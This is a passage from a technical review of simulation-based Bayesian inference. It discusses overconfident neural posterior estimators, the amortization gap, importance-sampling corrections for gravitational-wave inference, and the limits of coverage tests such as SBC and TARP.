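NRE largely avoids the problem with hard edges, because multiplying the estimated ratio by the prior gives exactly zero outside the prior's limits. But its classifier can still overfit. Suppose again that the data contain no information about θ. Genuine and shuffled pairs then look alike, and the best classifier outputs 0.5 for all of them, with an average cross-entropy loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. A classifier that memorises which training pairs are genuine can output values near 1 for those pairs and near 0 for the rest, which brings its training loss close to zero.

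Small changes in these outputs have large effects on the posterior, because the ratio is d/(1 − d). Raising d from 0.8 to 0.99 raises the ratio from 4 to 99. If a classifier doubles every log ratio, the effect is the same as counting every observation twice, and a roughly normal posterior under a flat prior becomes narrower by a factor of √2.

Overconfident NRE posteriors are well documented, but it is less clear that memorisation causes them. Hermans and colleagues measured the coverage of the posteriors but didn't trace the failures to overly extreme classifier outputs. They mention loss functions that give less weight to pairs the classifier already separates strongly, which would make sense if extreme outputs were the problem, but they say this approach has no theoretical guarantee and needs tuning for each problem. The lensing study doesn't settle the cause either, because it corrected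 the summed log ratios and not the classifier's outputs for individual images.

### Simulations that stop too early in the wrong place

Hermans and colleagues suggest that sequential methods, which simulate mainly where the previous round's estimate is high, could turn a small initial error into a larger one. Suppose a set of parameter values should have 10% of the posterior probability, but the first round gives it only 0.1%. If the second round runs 1,000 simulations, about one will come from that set instead of 100. With almost no evidence that these values fit the data well, the network may give them even less probability, and the third round may not simulate them at all.

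In principle, sequential NPE's correction should prevent this. If it reweights the training pairs, the rare simulations from a neglected area count for more. In the example, though, a single simulation would have to be weighted as 100, so the result would depend heavily on what that one run happened to produce. Reweighting cannot help if there are no simulations from the area.

The early rounds are also the most likely to go wrong. With a total budget of 1,024 simulations divided equally over ten rounds, the first network trains on about 100, and its errors determine the parameter values used for the next 100.

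This feedback remains a conjecture. It would explain why sequential methods have poor coverage on small simulation budgets, but ordinary overfitting in every round would produce a similar pattern. A test could separate the two explanations by drawing a fixed share of each round's parameters from the prior, so that no area stops being sampled, and comparing coverage with that of the unmodified method at the same total budget. If feedback is the main cause, coverage should improve substantially.

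### What theory guarantees as simulations increase

Frazier and colleagues analyze how the accuracy of NPE improves with more simulations. A researcher condenses n real observations into a few summary statistics and trains a network on N simulations. As n grows, the exact posterior narrows, so the network has to be more accurate. They show that the NPE posterior concentrates around the true parameter if N grows fast enough relative to n. In one worked example, this requires about 178,000 simulations.

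The proof needs several assumptions. Some are standard in large-sample statistics. For example, the summary statistics must behave regularly as n grows and contain enough information to identify the parameter. The critical assumption is that the network's average KL divergence from the exact posterior falls at a specified rate as N increases. Frazier and colleagues know of no proof that neural networks or normalizing flows achieve this rate. They also do not analyse sequential methods.

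A rough calculation shows why the rate matters. In general, no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of

N^(−β/(2β + d))

when it estimates a smooth conditional density from N examples. Here d is the number of parameters and summary statistics combined, and β measures how smooth the density is. Suppose that β = 2 and that the error has to fall to 1/√n, the rate at which the exact posterior narrows. Ignoring constant factors, this requires

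N = n^(1 + d/4).

For 1,000 observations, two parameters and two summary statistics, the guarantee requires N to be a million simulations. With five parameters and five statistics, it requires about 30 billion. Networks often do well with far fewer, presumably because most real posteriors are simpler than the worst case, but the guarantee does not apply with so few.

*Neural Variational Cut Posteriors without Upstream Data* (2025) derives how quickly the best conditional normalizing flow approaches its target, in KL divergence, as the network grows. The rate depends on properties such as how spiky the target is and how much it changes with the data, which researchers cannot check for a posterior they don't know. The result also applies to the best flow of a given size, but training on a finite sample may find a much worse one.

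*Two-way Guidance* (2026) bounds the error from training on a finite sample in terms of the number of fitted parameters, including those of the network that summarises the data. The proof requires the loss to be bounded and no fitted parameter to affect it too strongly, which one has to verify for each network design. Normalizing flows with normal tails generally fail the first condition, so the bound does not cover them. Their −log q grows without limit far from the centre, which is also why the NPE loss penalises missed parameter values so severely.

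*Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) gives results for a finite number of simulations, but measures the error by the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of smooth functions under two distributions. Coverage depends on whether the parameter is inside a region with a sharp boundary, so a small discrepancy doesn't directly bound coverage.

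One problem with skipping these theorems and applying the √(D/2) bound to a particular trained network is that the bound is loose. In the linear example with 1,000 simulations, D is about 0.011, so the bound allows a coverage error of up to seven percentage points, but the actual shortfall is half a point.

The more basic problem is that D is unknown. Held-out simulations give a good estimate of the network's expected loss, but this loss is D plus the average entropy, or spread, of the exact posterior. A researcher who doesn't know the exact posterior cannot separate the two. A held-out loss of 2.3 could come from a perfect estimate of a wide posterior or from a poor estimate of a narrow one.

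## What is the amortization gap, and does fitting each case separately close it?

An amortized estimator must approximate the posterior for every possible observation with a single set of weights. Even with unlimited simulations, a network of limited size may have to compromise between observations, so its posterior for any one of them can be worse than the best approximation in the same family of distributions. This loss of accuracy is the amortization gap.

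### The gap in variational autoencoders

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, defined and measured the amortization gap for variational autoencoders (VAEs), networks that learn to generate data such as images. A VAE's decoder turns a short vector of hidden variables z into an image, and its encoder takes an image x and returns an approximate posterior q(z | x). The encoder is an amortized estimator, with z in the role of θ. It usually outputs a normal distribution in which the components of z are independent.

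For a particular image, let p be the true posterior, q the encoder's output, and q* the member of the same family that is closest to p. The total error is then the sum of two parts:

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q* ‖ p) + [KL(q ‖ p) − KL(q* ‖ p)].

The first part is the approximation gap, the error that remains because no member of the family matches the true posterior. The part in brackets is the amortization gap.

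Cremer and colleagues found q* by optimizing a separate mean and variance for each image, without the encoder, until the fit stopped improving. This was slow, so they used only 1,000 images from each of the two easier datasets and 100 from the hardest. The table gives the average gaps for the normal family, in nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms).

| Training images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
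|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Simplified colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 14.75 | 37.47 |

On the harder datasets, most of the error came from sharing one encoder across images. A larger encoder reduced the amortization gap on clothing images from 4.22 to 3.09 nats, but it also overfitted, so some of the gain disappeared on new images. More flexible distributions reduced the amortization gap as well as the approximation gap. When Cremer and colleagues cut the encoder down to a single linear layer, replacing the normal distribution with a normalizing flow reduced the amortization gap from 43 to 13 nats, because the flow's own networks did part of the inference otherwise left to the encoder.

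These numbers are mainly of historical interest, since the networks were small. The balance between the amortization and approximation gaps is probably also different for scientific simulators. A VAE's decoder trains together with its encoder, and Cremer and colleagues found that it learns to produce true posteriors that suit the chosen approximating family, which keeps the approximation gap small. A simulator's posterior is determined by the scientific model and does not adapt to the family in this way.

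### The other direction of the divergence

VAEs minimize KL(q ‖ p), which averages over the approximation q. This divergence heavily penalizes q for placing probability where the true posterior p has almost none, but it may penalize q only slightly for missing part of the posterior. NPE minimizes KL(p ‖ q), which averages over the true posterior and so heavily penalizes q for leaving out plausible values.

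The same decomposition works with p and q swapped. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026) defines the gap for NPE by comparing the network weights that minimize the average loss over all simulated data with those that would minimize the loss at the one observation of interest.

This example, an original calculation rather than a published result, shows how the amortization gap affects coverage. Suppose the exact posterior is always normal, with standard deviation 1 for half of all observations and 2 for the other half. The network outputs the correct mean for every observation but has to use the same standard deviation σ for all of them. There is no approximation gap, because a normal distribution can match each posterior exactly. We also assume unlimited simulations, so all of the error comes from sharing σ across observations.

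For an observation whose true standard deviation is s, the NPE loss exceeds its minimum by

ln(σ/s) + s²/(2σ²) − 1/2.

Averaged over the two halves, this is lowest when σ² equals the average true variance, (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, so σ = 1.58. A VAE-style objective would instead set 1/σ² to the average inverse variance, (1 + 1/4)/2 = 0.625, which gives σ = 1.26.

| | NPE objective, KL(p ‖ q) | VAE objective, KL(q ‖ p) |
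|---|---|---|
| Best shared standard deviation | 1.58 | 1.26 |
| Amortization gap | 0.112 nats | 0.112 nats |
| Coverage of 95% regions, true standard deviation 1 | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| Coverage of 95% regions, true standard deviation 2 | 87.9% | 78.5% |
| Average coverage | 93.8% | 88.6% |

The gap is the same size in both columns, but the VAE objective loses more than five times as much average coverage as the NPE objective, which favours NPE. NPE's average coverage of 93.8% is close to 95%, but for observations in the second half, its regions miss the truth 12% of the time instead of 5%. The same network is slightly overconfident on average at the 95% level but conservative at the 68% level, where its regions cover the truth about 73% of the time.

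A real network would learn such an obvious difference between two groups, but it may well miss subtler differences in width or shape, which would affect coverage similarly.

### Further optimization for one observation

The most direct fix is to start from the network's output for one observation and keep optimizing it for that observation alone. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) describes this for VAEs, where a few steps of gradient descent improve the network's initial mean and variance.

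*ELPAC* (2026) applies the idea to a model that estimates how far a disease has progressed in each subject. It freezes everything the subjects share and runs between 1 and 50 optimization steps on each subject's posterior. On synthetic data, the refined estimates correlated better with the true stages than the network's initial estimates did, at every number of steps tested. This is evidence that the point estimates improved, but it doesn't show whether the uncertainty became more accurate.

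Fitting each case separately is difficult for simulators for two reasons. The first is that the optimization usually needs a likelihood. We can estimate KL(q ‖ p), up to a constant, by drawing samples from q and evaluating p(x | θ) p(θ) at each. Estimating KL(p ‖ q) at a single observation requires samples from the true posterior, which is what we are trying to find.

The other difficulty is that optimizing KL(q ‖ p) can itself cause overconfidence. Suppose two parameters each have a posterior standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the family contains only independent normals. The best fit by KL(q ‖ p) has standard deviations of √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.44, so its 95% interval for each parameter covers the truth only 61% of the time. The best fit by KL(p ‖ q) has standard deviations of 1, so its interval for each parameter has the correct coverage. Neither fit has an amortization gap,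 because each is the best fit for this one observation. Refining an NPE posterior with the VAE objective could therefore close the gap but reduce coverage. A more flexible family makes this less likely.

### Reweighting gravitational-wave posteriors

Importance sampling also uses the likelihood, but it corrects the network's samples without refitting anything. It works as follows.

1. Draw n parameter values θᵢ from the network's posterior q(θ | x).
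2. Give each one the weight wᵢ = p(x | θᵢ) p(θᵢ) / q(θᵢ | x).
3. Use the weighted samples in place of the original ones.

The weights are large for values to which the network gave too little density and small for values to which it gave too much. If the network is exactly right, all the weights are equal. The effective number of samples is (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ², which is small when a few samples carry most of the weight. Dividing it by the number of samples, n, gives the sample efficiency, which is also a check on the network for that observation.

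*Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (Dax, Green and colleagues, 2022) used importance sampling to correct DINGO, an NPE network for black-hole mergers. Astronomers can compute the likelihood of a gravitational-wave signal, but standard samplers evaluate it so many times that an analysis with the slowest signal models takes months.

The first test compared DINGO with standard MCMC on two well-studied mergers. For the harder one, the original network was visibly off, with a discrepancy of up to 0.053 nats for a single parameter. Reweighting reduced the largest discrepancy to 0.002 nats, about the level at which astronomers treat two posteriors as the same. The second test covered 42 mergers, with 100,000 samples each. With one signal model, the median efficiency was 10.9%, or about 10,900 effective samples, and an analysis took under an hour. With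 a slower model, the median efficiency was 4.4% and an analysis took about ten hours.

Low efficiency did flag bad cases. When Dax and colleagues gave the network data with a burst of detector noise and no signal, the efficiency was about 0.001%. It was about 0.01% for data they had deliberately corrupted to mislead the network. Efficiency was also low for several real mergers with known data problems.

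An efficiency of a few percent can result from moderate errors in many parameters, because the efficiencies of independent parameters multiply. In the two-group example, reweighting would have an efficiency of 80% in both halves. With fourteen independent parameters and errors of that size in each, the joint efficiency would be about 4%.

Reweighting works much better for posteriors that are too wide than for those that are too narrow, as *Fast and accurate parameter estimation of high-redshift sources with the Einstein Telescope* (2025) points out. The paper reports an efficiency of about 16% on a simulated merger for a planned detector. For a single normal parameter, a proposal twice as wide as the true posterior has an efficiency of 66%. If the proposal is narrower than about 71% of the true width, the weights have infinite variance, and a few extreme samples dominate no matter how many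 are drawn. The uncalibrated lensing posteriors of Jarugula and colleagues were roughly 42% of the necessary width, so reweighting them would have had this problem even if a likelihood had been available.

A high efficiency can also be misleading. If the true posterior has two equal, well-separated peaks and the network covers only one, all of its samples get nearly the same weight and the efficiency is close to 100%. Cremer and colleagues warn about this problem in their own use of importance weights. Dax and colleagues argue that NPE should avoid it, because KL(p ‖ q) is infinite if q is zero anywhere the true posterior isn't. But a network trained on finitely many simulations may give the second peak so little density that none of 100,000 samples lands there. Dax and colleagues report that, in rare cases, DINGO's posteriors had tails that were too thin.

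Two later projects show how the method has held up.

| Study | Real mergers | Median efficiency | Time per merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dax and colleagues | 42, two detectors | 10.9% (4.4% with the slower signal model) | Under 1 hour (about 10 hours) |
| Kofler and colleagues | 48, two or three detectors | 4.2% | About 5 to 10 minutes |
| Pinchbeck and colleagues | 38 high-mass, two detectors | 7% | 3 minutes to 1.5 hours for 29 of them, up to 35 hours for the rest |

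Kofler, Dax and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers*, trained one network to handle different combinations of detectors and frequency ranges. Its median efficiency was 4.2%, compared with 1.4% for an ordinary DINGO network trained as a baseline. The drop from 2022 reflects differences between the studies, not a real decline. With only the two detectors used in the earlier study, the new network reached 11%. The earlier study also benefited from a slower algorithm that aligns the signals, although an error in its likelihood probably lowered its scores.

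Additional detectors make the posterior narrower and harder to learn. On simulated mergers, the efficiency was 27% with one detector, 7% with two and 3% with three. Kofler and colleagues report that the network was well calibrated in all three settings, so its calibration was good on average despite substantial errors in individual posteriors.

*BilbyFlow* (Pinchbeck, Thrane and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar tool into a software package that many gravitational-wave astronomers already use. For nine of the 38 mergers, the efficiency was below the target of 1%. The network produces thousands of samples in about a second, so nearly all the time is spent correcting them. The speed of amortized inference therefore depends on how much accuracy the user wants. *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (Ko and Domke, 2026) likewise offers importance sampling as an optional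 step, for a network that handles many statistical models, and finds that it can improve accuracy.

### Passing doubtful cases to a slower sampler

When a researcher has thousands of datasets, it makes sense to spend the extra effort only on those that need it. *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (Li, Vehtari and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-step procedure for doing this.

1. Run the amortized network on every dataset. Accept its posterior unless the dataset looks unusual, meaning that its summary statistics are further from the average training simulation than those of 95% of the simulations.
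2. Reweight the posteriors of the unusual datasets. A diagnostic called Pareto k̂ measures how strongly the largest weights dominate. Accept the result if k̂ is at most 0.7.
3. Run MCMC on the remaining datasets, with the network's samples as starting points, and accept the result if the separate chains agree.

They tested this on four problems. The first used data from a deliberately wider prior than the one behind the training simulations, and the last two used real data from experiments on mice and people.

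| Problem | Datasets | Accepted at step 1 | At step 2 | At step 3 | Unresolved | Total time | Estimated time with MCMC for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 1,000 | 523 | 357 | 87 | 33 | 15 minutes | 85 minutes |
| Regression with yes/no outcomes | 10,000 | 9,519 | 425 | 56 | 0 | 5 minutes | 11 hours |
| Perception in mice | 8,526 | 7,213 | 1,215 | 69 | 29 | 37 minutes | 37 hours |
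| Human decisions | 15,000 | 13,498 | 827 | 554 | 121 | 11 hours | 193 hours |

The first step is the weak point because it tests whether a dataset is unusual, and an amortization gap can be just as large for ordinary data. In the two-group example, a test of this kind would accept nearly all the observations whose posteriors are too narrow. The test also rejects good posteriors. In the regression problem, all the datasets came from the same prior as the training simulations, so the test flagged about 5% of them simply because of where its threshold lies, and the rejected posteriors appeared to be good. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a more typical dataset doesn't necessarily have a more accurate posterior. In their comparison with long MCMC runs, posteriors accepted at step 1 were less accurate than reweighted ones, though still mostly good.

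They suggest sending every dataset through the second step when accuracy is critical, which seems worth the extra computing time. If time scales in proportion to the number of datasets, reweighting would take about 26 minutes for all of the mouse data and eight hours for the human decisions. More datasets would then fail the k̂ test and need MCMC, but the total time would probably still be far less than running MCMC on everything.

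Amortization may not be worthwhile when there are only a few hundred datasets and the likelihood is fast to compute. *From Mice to Trains* (2026) compares an amortized estimator with MCMC on 500 simulated networks of connected nodes. Training the estimator took 39 minutes and computing all 500 posteriors then took less than a second, while MCMC took 33 minutes in total. The two methods gave similar parameter estimates, but only MCMC passed a calibration test of the log-likelihood, which depends on all the parameters together.

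### Why single-observation methods can still be more overconfident

Reweighting and MCMC both need a computable likelihood, which many simulators lack. The alternative is to run more simulations near the observation. *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* proposes two ways to do this. One keeps the network's summary of the data but replaces its posterior with approximate Bayesian computation, because a good summary can be easier to learn than a good posterior for every observation. The other retrains the summary on simulations that resemble the observation. *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models* (2026) runs sequential NPE from a better starting point, a network already trained on a related problem. It repeatedly simulates from the network's current posterior for the observation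 and updates the network.

Hermans and colleagues found sequential methods more overconfident than amortized ones, even though a sequential method fits one observation at a time and doesn't have to compromise between observations. This can happen because fitting each observation separately removes only the amortization gap, which is the loss that would remain even with unlimited simulations. The network still has errors from training on a limited number of simulations.

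The error from having few simulations can easily be larger than the amortization gap. In the earlier regression example with 40 simulations, the model could represent the exact posterior for every observation, so it had no amortization gap. Its 95% regions still covered the truth only 67% of the time. The two-group example had unlimited simulations but a shared width, and its average coverage was 93.8%. Both examples are artificial, but they show that removing the gap may do little for coverage when simulations are scarce.

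Sharing one network across observations may even help. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that limiting the capacity of a VAE's encoder prevents overfitting, because a small encoder shared across all the data can't tailor its output closely to each training example. If the same holds for NPE, a sequential method loses some of this protection as it concentrates on one observation. Nobody seems to have tested this directly for simulators, and the feedback between rounds that Hermans and colleagues suspect would also explain their result.

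Single-observation methods also take a lot of computation to test, because every test case needs its own simulations. Correcting each posterior is much easier to justify when a likelihood is available, because the importance weights give at least some evidence about the specific posterior the researcher will use.

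## What can a coverage test show, and what does it miss?

If researchers can't evaluate the likelihood, they can't compute importance weights and have to rely on tests with fresh simulations. The common tests all check where the true parameter ranks among samples from the estimated posterior.

### Three rank tests

An expected-coverage curve plots coverage against credibility level. Building a separate region for every level would be slow, but *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (Lemos, Coogan and colleagues, 2023) describes a shortcut that handles all levels at once.

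1. Simulate new pairs of parameters and data.
2. For each pair, draw samples from the estimated posterior q(θ | x).
3. Record the share of samples that have a higher density than the true parameter.
4. For each credibility level, find the proportion of pairs whose share is below that level. This is the expected coverage.

For instance, if 70% of the samples have a higher density than the true parameter, that parameter is inside the 95% region but outside the 50% region. An exact posterior gives a diagonal line, and an overconfident one gives a curve below it.

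Simulation-based calibration (SBC) ranks the parameter values themselves. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as a check on any algorithm that produces posterior samples.

1. Draw a true value from the prior and simulate data from it.
2. Draw L samples from the estimated posterior for those data.
3. Count how many samples are smaller than the true value. This count is the rank, a whole number from 0 to L.
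4. Repeat for many simulated datasets and plot a histogram of the ranks.

Given the data, the true value is a random draw from the exact posterior. If the L samples come from the same distribution, the true value is equally likely to take any rank among them, so the histogram of ranks should be flat. Too many ranks at the extremes (a ∪ shape) mean the posteriors are too narrow, as in the lensing study, while a ∩ shape means they are too wide. If the samples tend to be too low, the histogram slopes up to the right.

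SBC can rank any single number computed from the parameters, or from the parameters and the data together. Laplante and colleagues note that ranking the estimated density q(θ | x) turns SBC into the expected-coverage test. The 95% region contains the true parameter unless the parameter's estimated density ranks in the lowest 5%, so the coverage curve is a cumulative version of the histogram of these ranks.

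Lemos and colleagues propose Tests of Accuracy with Random Points (TARP), which checks coverage by ranking distances. For each simulated dataset, TARP picks a reference point and records the share of posterior samples that are closer to it than the true parameter is. If the posterior is exact, this share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. TARP doesn't require evaluating the posterior density, so it can be used with models that only produce samples. Lemos and colleagues used it to check reconstructed galaxy images with 256 unknown pixels, where computing highest-density regions was infeasible. With 500 simulations, it distinguished an exact sampler from a slightly biased one.

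*An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) points out that coverage plots respond strongly to a wrong width but only weakly to bias, and it recommends using them with P–P plots, which show the cumulative distribution of one parameter's ranks. Suppose a normal posterior has the right width but its mean is always half a standard deviation too low. Its 95% region still covers the truth 92% of the time, but 69% of the true values fall in the upper half of the posterior instead of 50%, which is obvious in a rank histogram.

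### How many test simulations are enough?

With n independent test pairs and a true coverage of C, the standard error of the measured coverage is √(C(1 − C)/n).

| Test pairs | Standard error at 95% coverage | Expected misses of an exact 99.9% region |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5 percentage points | 0.2 |
| 500 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 0.3 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 0.07 | 100 |

Deistler and colleagues say that SBC and highest-density coverage typically need 1,000 to 10,000 simulations to be reliable. With 500 simulations, a test could easily miss the shortfall in the earlier two-group example, where average coverage was 93.8%. With 5,000, the same shortfall would be about four standard errors.

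High credibility levels are much harder to check. A 99.9% region should miss the truth once in 1,000 cases, so 500 test pairs should produce an average of 0.5 misses. A network that misses five times as often as it should will still show one miss or none in 29% of such tests. Even a test with no misses is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.6%. A test of ordinary size therefore gives little reassurance to anyone who relies on the far tails of a posterior.

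The curve can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Every point on it comes from the same test pairs, so a few unlucky cases can push a long stretch of the curve below the diagonal. SBC produces one histogram per parameter, so the risk of a false alarm grows with the number of parameters. With 20 independent checks at the 5% significance level, an exact posterior fails at least one 64% of the time. A stricter threshold for each check reduces these false alarms but makes real errors harder to detect.

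Suppose a network's 95% regions contain the true parameters in 475 of 500 new simulations. The average coverage of these regions, over parameters drawn from this prior and data from this simulator, is then probably between 93% and 97%. As Talts and colleagues stress, this calibration does not guarantee that the posterior covers the truth for any single observation, or that the model is rich enough to describe reality. The test also requires simulations that were not used to train or select the network. If a researcher trains ten networks and keeps the one with the best measured coverage, that measurement will tend to overstate how well calibrated the network is, so the chosen network needs another test on new simulations.

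### Wrong posteriors that pass

An estimator that always returns the prior has perfect coverage because the test draws its true parameters from that prior, so 95% of them fall inside the estimator's 95% region.

Lemos and colleagues tested the prior as a posterior estimate for a parameter with a standard normal prior and 50 precise measurements per dataset. The exact posterior was about 70 times narrower than the prior, yet the prior passed the expected-coverage test. It also passed TARP when they drew the reference points at random, independently of the data. TARP detected the error only when they placed each reference point near one of the measurements, because the true parameter was then much closer to the reference point than most of the prior samples were.

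*Diagnostics for Conditional Density Models and Bayesian Inference Algorithms* (Zhao, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2021) proves that an estimator can ignore part of the data and still produce perfectly uniform ranks, as long as it returns the correct posterior given the part it uses. An estimator that always returns the prior is the extreme case, because it ignores all the data.

For example, suppose θ has a standard normal prior and each dataset consists of ten readings of θ, with normal errors of standard deviation 1. An estimator that uses only the first reading, and returns the exact posterior given that reading, has exactly the right coverage at every level. But its posterior has a standard deviation of 0.71, compared with 0.30 for the posterior given all ten readings (original calculation).

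The estimator's errors on different datasets also cancel in this example. For about five datasets in six, its 95% region contains more than 95% of the exact posterior probability, and for the rest it contains less. If the first reading is 3 and the other nine average 0, the region runs from 0.11 to 2.89 and contains only 70% of the exact posterior probability, so the estimator is overconfident on that dataset even though it passes the coverage test.

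The expected-coverage test can even miss an error that is the same for every observation. Suppose the estimate is a standard normal distribution, but the exact posterior is that distribution folded at zero, so θ is always positive. Half of the estimated probability is then on impossible values. The estimator's 95% region runs from −1.96 to 1.96, and 95% of the exact posterior is between 0 and 1.96, so coverage is correct at this level, as it is at every other. An ordinary rank histogram would reveal the error, because all the true values would be in the upper half.

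TARP might not detect a faulty estimator. If its reference points are spread symmetrically around zero, the errors from points on the left exactly cancel those from points on the right, and the estimator passes the test. The estimator fails, as it should, if all the reference points are on one side of zero.

Lemos and colleagues prove that if both densities are continuous and TARP's coverage is correct at all levels for every rule that chooses reference points from the data, the estimate must equal the exact posterior. A real test tries only one rule or a few, so passing it doesn't prove that the estimate is exact. TARP can still find errors that the expected-coverage test misses. In one experiment, the researchers made each posterior's error depend on the true parameter but kept the overall distribution of errors the same as for an exact posterior. The expected-coverage curve stayed on the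 diagonal, but TARP's curve clearly departed from it.

Lipp, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Coverage Plots for Simulation-Based Inference*, conclude from experiments and theory that the expected-coverage plot does not, in general, reliably indicate how well a posterior fits. They propose a ratio coverage plot, which they report does not miss the same problems. It requires an estimate of the ratio between the network's posterior and the exact one.

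The ratio p(θ | x)/q(θ | x) shows where the estimator differs from the exact posterior. Whenever they differ, the ratio is above 1 in some region, and the estimator assigns that region less probability than the exact posterior does. For an estimator that returns the prior, the ratio is the likelihood divided by the evidence, which is large near the true parameter, so the error is easy to see. One can estimate the ratio as in NRE, by training a classifier to separate genuine (θ, x) pairs from pairs whose θ comes from the estimator. But a poor classifier may put the ratio near 1 everywhere and hide a real error.

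### A cosmology test case

Deliberately wrong estimators show what a test can miss, but not whether researchers run into such failures in practice. In *Coverage is not enough*, Alokda, Porciani and Eggemeier (2026) looked for such failures in a realistic problem with one unknown parameter, f_NL, which describes how far the density fluctuations in the early universe departed from a normal distribution.

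Their data described how clumps of dark matter cluster. The power spectrum, which measures clustering between pairs of points, gave 7 numbers per simulation, and the bispectrum, which measures it among triples, gave 62. They used 1,000 simulations, with f_NL between −300 and 300, to train and validate a version of NRE that compares each genuine parameter-data pair with several false ones. They then used 1,000 test simulations with a true f_NL of 0 to compare its posteriors with those from a conventional analysis, which assumes that the data are normally distributed around their predicted values.

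The network passed both SBC and TARP, yet its posteriors were often wider than those of the conventional analysis. The two methods agreed well on the posterior mean and skewness. Their variances agreed on average but less well in individual simulations, and the tails differed more. The largest differences came from combining the power spectrum and the bispectrum.

The conventional analysis isn't an exact reference, since the assumption of normality is harder to justify for the bispectrum. But the network's posterior from the combined data was sometimes wider than its posterior from either statistic alone. Averaged over the prior, adding data cannot increase the variance of an exact posterior. The comparison used a single true value, so it suggests an error in the network but doesn't strictly prove one. The theorem of Zhao and colleagues offers a possible explanation. A network that learned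 to use only part of the information in the 69 numbers would have wider posteriors and still pass the coverage test, and 1,000 simulations are few for learning how to combine all 69.

Alokda and colleagues conclude more broadly that tests should also examine an estimator at a fixed parameter value, because the real universe has only one true value. But even an exact posterior's coverage can vary with the value chosen. With a standard normal prior and a single reading whose error has standard deviation 1, the exact 95% region covers a true value of 0 in 99.4% of datasets but a true value of 2 in only 78%, because the prior pulls the estimate towards zero. Low coverage at one value therefore doesn't show that a network has approximated the posterior badly. It is more informative to compare the network with another method at the same value, as Alokda and colleagues did.

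*Coverage is not enough* (Alokda, 2026), a talk on the same project, also used the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one posterior into the other. This distance is sensitive to differences in shape that coverage misses, but it requires a second posterior for comparison, which many simulation studies don't have.

### Tests for individual observations

To check the posterior for one observation directly, we would need many true parameters that could have produced exactly those data, but simulations with continuous data give only one parameter for each dataset. Local tests therefore use a second model, trained to pool information from similar datasets.

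The Local Coverage Test of Zhao and colleagues estimates coverage as a function of the data x. For each test pair, it records whether the true parameter is below a given quantile of the estimated posterior, such as the median. A regression model then predicts the probability of this event from x. For the median, the predicted probability should be 50% at every x. The test averages the squared deviations from the expected probabilities over a grid of quantiles. It then retrains the regression many times, replacing the true parameters' ranks in the estimated posterior with uniform random numbers, to estimate how large a deviation could arise by chance.

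In the ten-reading example, this test could find the error that the global tests miss. When the first reading is 3 and the others average 0, the true parameter is almost always below the estimated median of 1.5. But a first reading that far from the others occurs in only about 22 of 5,000 simulated datasets, so the regression must learn the pattern mostly from less extreme cases. Zhao and colleagues found that the test's power, its chance of detecting a real error, depends on the regression's accuracy. They recommend choosing the regression model with the lowest error on held-out data. A researcher who tests many observations also has to allow for false alarms.

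Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues (2023), in *L-C2ST*, use a classifier instead. It trains on genuine pairs (θ, x) and on pairs in which a sample from the estimated posterior for the same x replaces θ. The best possible classifier would output

d(θ, x) = p(θ | x) / [p(θ | x) + q(θ | x)],

which is 0.5 wherever the two posteriors agree. To check a particular observation, one draws samples from its estimated posterior and averages (d − 0.5)². The same classifier works for any observation, and a plot of its outputs shows which parameter values have too much or too little probability.

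With the best possible classifier and unlimited samples, this average is zero only if the estimated posterior is exact at that observation. Linhart and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions never hold in practice, so they retrain the classifier many times on shuffled labels and use the resulting scores to set a rejection threshold. For normalizing flows, a version that needs less computation compares the noise values that the flow assigns to true parameters with standard normal noise.

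On two benchmark problems, L-C2ST performed comparably to a classifier test that had access to samples from the true posterior, and better than local tests of highest-density coverage. One reason may be that highest-density coverage can be right at every observation even when the posterior is badly wrong, as in the folded-normal example.

*CoLT* (Chen, Bansal and Scott, 2025) introduces the Conditional Localization Test, which replaces TARP's random reference points with ones chosen by a neural network. For each x, the network is trained to pick the point around which the exact and estimated posteriors differ most in probability. A second learned function can change the distance measure, which helps when the posterior lies along a thin curve. The test then ranks the true parameter's distance from the chosen point, as TARP does. It still averages these ranks over many datasets, so it doesn't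 give a separate result for each observation, but the learned reference points make it harder for errors to cancel.

Chen and colleagues demonstrate the method by adding small amounts of noise to a tree-shaped posterior. The table shows how often two of the tests detected the error at a 5% significance level.

| Standard deviation of the added noise | Conditional Localization Test | Classifier test |
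|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 87.7% | 0% |
| 0.04 | 100% | 6.5% |

SBC and TARP did somewhat better than the classifier but were not competitive with the new test. Chen and colleagues report that their method consistently beat existing tests on a range of benchmark problems. But the tree example suits their method, because the method's learned distance can adapt to the thin branches. The classifier's detection rate of 0% at the lower noise level is also suspicious. A correctly calibrated test should reject about 5% of the time even when there is no error, so this result suggests that the classifier was failing in this setting or that its threshold was too strict.

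All three methods depend on how well another model was trained or how well a search worked. If they find no error, the posterior may be good, or the second model may have been too weak to detect the problem. The second model is often trained on fewer simulations than the estimator, and it has to detect errors that remained after the estimator's own training. A rejection is stronger evidence, provided the threshold is right and the final test uses different simulations from the search, since a wide enough search will find some apparent discrepancy in any finite sample.

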